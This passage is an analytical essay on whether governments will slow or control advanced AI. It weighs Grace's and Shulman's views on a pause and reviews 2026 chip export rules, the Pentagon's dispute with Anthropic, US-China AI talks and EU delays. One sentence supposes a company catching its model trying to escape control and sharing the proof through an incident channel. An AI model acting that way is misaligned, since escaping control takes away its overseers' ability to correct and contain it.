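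Grace thought people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down far too quickly, treating the difficulty as a reason not to try even though they enthusiastically took on extremely hard technical problems. She argued that societies often neglect or restrain valuable technologies. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also argued that cooperation can happen without a grand treaty. Nobody has to negotiate a ban on eating sand, and if building dangerous AI is plainly against the builder's own interests, good information might be enough to stop much of it.

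Shulman replied that she was overestimating how many powerful people shared her fears. Most policymakers found the risks too speculative to outweigh the benefits of rapid progress. Near the end of his presidency, Barack Obama had asked his scientific advisers about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and concluded that the threat was not immediate enough to need attention. The public was somewhat worried, but less than it was about climate change and nuclear war, and countries still burned fossil fuels and kept their nuclear weapons. Shulman thought companies would be much more willing to fund safety research or open their models to testing than to stop work. Stronger evidence would help every policy, including a pause.

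Campaigners for an immediate pause reject this political reasoning. They think support grows when people ask for what they want, and that an alarming accident will lead to a pause only if the public already knows the idea. They also dispute that rivals would simply catch up, because a country that copies American models and smuggles American chips would slow down too if the Americans stopped. Shulman granted some truth in this but still expected the gap to shrink, with most of the slowing coming early, when it matters least.

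Shulman's case against a pause by one country is stronger than his case for waiting. Campaigners can promote the idea of a pause now without any country stopping alone, and he favours a binding agreement among the great powers. Waiting also depends on someone recognising the right moment. If the warning signs are as open to dispute as Yudkowsky expects, or a law takes a year to pass, the months when a pause would be most useful could pass before one begins.

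## What governments had done by December 2026

### Is the evidence clear yet?

Shulman's forecast applies only once leaders have clear evidence of what AI can do. By late 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government disputed that AI was a source of national power. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed it at summits in May, September and November. American officials had started calling it "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers.

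The Pentagon had signed a $200 million contract with the AI company Anthropic in July 2025 and had built the company's Claude models into its systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models to break into computers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. It relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's work. Such a speed-up is close to the sign Shulman told Patel to watch for, but a politician could easily dismiss an estimate by outside forecasters.

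The condition Shulman described to Wiblin was "clear evidence that AI had reached such spectacular capabilities", which is a higher bar than general agreement that AI matters. A leader can value AI as a weapon and an export without believing that a rival a few months ahead could leave the country helpless. Leaders were also much more convinced of AI's usefulness than of its danger. Around the time of the September summit, Trump's position on regulating advanced AI was that he would "leave it exactly where it is", according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. Shulman's condition was therefore only partly met, and what governments did in 2026 mostly reflects their belief that AI is useful.

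| Purpose | Date | Measure | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| National power | From October 2022 | US controls on exports of AI chips to China | Binding: exporters need licences |
| National power | March 2026 | Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Binding on Pentagon contracts; courts divided |
| National power | 19 November 2026 | US rule on remote access to AI chips | Binding: extends licensing to chips in foreign data centres |
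| Safety | September 2026 | US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | Political commitment only |
| Safety | 2026 | Federal Trade Commission investigates Anthropic and OpenAI | Uses existing law; creates no new rule |
| Safety | 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss human control of military AI | None |
| Loosening | December 2025 | US executive order against state AI laws | Directs federal agencies; cannot repeal state laws |
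| Delay | 2026 | EU postpones its high-risk AI rules | Binding: gives companies until December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Chips that China could still rent

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Four years later, Chinese companies that could not import the chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The Commerce Department announced a rule against this on 15 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau is responsible for export controls.

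The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A company whose ultimate parent is Chinese counts as Chinese wherever it operates. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. American-owned buyers in those five countries can be exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.

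Those reports would give officials some of the records needed to track hardware. The rule also bears on Shulman's argument about regulatory havens. Countries that host data centres for Chinese customers were already acting as havens in a small way, and Washington could apply its rules to them because they depend on American chips. That makes it less likely that a small country could defy the great powers on AI, at least while chip supply stays so concentrated.

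Even under these controls, Bessent said, China could buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, with a licence. A government convinced that a few months' lead could decide a war would probably not let its rival buy such a chip at all. Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to make its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind. If China catches up, the United States will lose a way to slow it down and a way to know how many chips it has. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two countries had not settled their disputes over chips and export controls when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rental rule took effect on the day of that meeting.

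Europe has mostly tried to catch up in AI by spending money. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced AI.

Someone who believes Shulman's forecast can cite the chip rules as good evidence that states will take control of AI's most important input, even beyond their own borders. The rules also fit his 2024 remark that a mild arms race had begun. A sceptic can answer that governments have restricted exports of military technology for generations, and that these rules impose no requirements on the American companies building the most advanced AI. Both readings are reasonable, but the chip rules support only the part of the forecast about competition between states.

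### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon used its power more directly against an American company when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) traces the dispute to failed negotiations over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

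Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The power to apply this label exists mainly to keep compromised products out of government systems. The government announced its decision on social media on 27 February 2026 and dated the formal determination 3 March.

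Because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts first split in the spring, which left Anthropic unable to win Pentagon contracts and defence contractors unable to use Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors could still use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies could keep working with the company. In August a judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products were no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk.

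This is some evidence against the objection that governments are too slow. The Pentagon went from a public announcement to a formal determination in four days because it already had the legal power. The courts took about seven months to reach their main rulings. In an intelligence explosion, an executive using existing powers might act in time even if a legislature could not. That is a good reason to take seriously Shulman's insistence on building the means of regulation early. In this case, though, the executive acted against a company that had asked for limits on military use.

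The Pentagon was understandably worried about letting a supplier decide which lawful operations its software could support, and its dispute with Anthropic was not about AI takeover. Shulman himself thinks no army wants weapons that a supplier could control. The safeguard he proposes, AI that refuses illegal orders, is narrower than Anthropic's limits, which would have ruled out some lawful uses.

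The government stopped buying from Anthropic, which suggests that officials thought they could replace Claude with another supplier's model. It did not take control of the company or supervise its research. I therefore think the sceptic's reading of this case is stronger, although a believer could see the Pentagon's behaviour as an early sign of the state control that Shulman and Armstrong predicted in 2011.

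### Talks with Beijing

The September talks between American and Chinese officials were the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the White House published a fact sheet on what the leaders had agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), included both commitments and a promise of another round of talks in November.

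An incident channel could be valuable in the situation Shulman worries about most. If an American company caught its model trying to escape control, officials could use the channel to share the kind of proof that Shulman thinks would help rivals cooperate. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to disclose. Without a duty to report, a government could withhold the incident its rival most needed to know about.

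US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but later said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first version would cover an automated air-defence system choosing to fire at a single drone, while the second probably would not. Neither settles whether a person must understand the decision or can simply approve a machine's recommendation.

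China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should work together on safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions or describe an agreement about them. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. By comparison, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written account.

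The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission enforces consumer protection law, so it can act against a company that misleads customers about safety. It has no general power to decide how capable an AI system may be or how quickly a company may build one.

Shulman's supporters can point out that two rival governments began discussing AI risks before any catastrophe forced them to, even though the American president opposed new regulation. Sceptics can reply that the governments did little more than talk. The talks are encouraging mainly because they give officials contacts in the other government, and they are weak evidence that either government would accept limits on its own AI.

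### Rules loosened or delayed

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Companies originally had to comply by August 2026, or by August 2027 if the AI was part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The EU has moved those deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028. The first delay is sixteen months. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every eight months, the figure Shulman used in 2023, it would quadruple in that time.

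The European Commission argued that companies could not reasonably comply before the technical standards were ready. The delay is also weak evidence of how Europe would treat an intelligence explosion, since the high-risk rules mostly concern discrimination and product safety. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties, which include assessing and reducing large-scale risks.

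The US federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing more. In September 2026, Trump named the Justice Department as the main guardrail on advanced AI.

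These decisions are some evidence against the forecast, because governments were relaxing rules while AI was becoming more powerful. Shulman's condition partly answers this objection, since leaders who don't yet believe in the danger have little reason to make sacrifices to guard against it. Overriding the states would also give the federal government more control over AI, which it could later use to restrict development or speed it up. But if every failure to regulate is taken as proof that the evidence is not yet clear, nothing that happens before an intelligence explosion could count against the forecast.

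### What the public wants

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Majorities in both parties held this view, so a politician from either party could try to slow AI down without defying most of their own voters.

There is little sign that public worry has changed federal policy. The chip rule that followed a month later was aimed at China, and the Shenzhen talks did not address the pace of development. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described officials discussing safeguards with China while Trump rejected them in public, which suggests the administration did not expect to win votes by promising restraint. People can also tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, so their answers do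 not show whether they would accept slower growth, or a smaller lead over China, in exchange for more caution. Public worry might matter more after a serious accident, when a politician would need support for drastic action at short notice.

### Why early action is only indirect evidence

Governments took these steps before the kind of intelligence explosion Shulman describes. His supporters can argue that if governments license chips and set up emergency channels on today's evidence, they are likely to do more when the evidence is stronger, as they did with Covid-19, and will already have some of the officials and legal powers they need.

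The record could just as easily overstate how strongly governments will intervene. Restricting a rival country's access to chips is easy to justify to voters, but slowing a country's own companies risks its lead, and that risk would look greatest during an intelligence explosion. Governments that have only restricted rivals may just do more of that. They might also know less about the strongest systems than they do today, if companies kept those systems for internal research and the systems improved faster than officials could examine them.

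An act of restraint that put a government at a disadvantage would be much better evidence. For example, a government might order its own leading company to wait or let a rival's inspectors into its data centres. No government had done either by December 2026. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay training its next model, but it made that decision itself.
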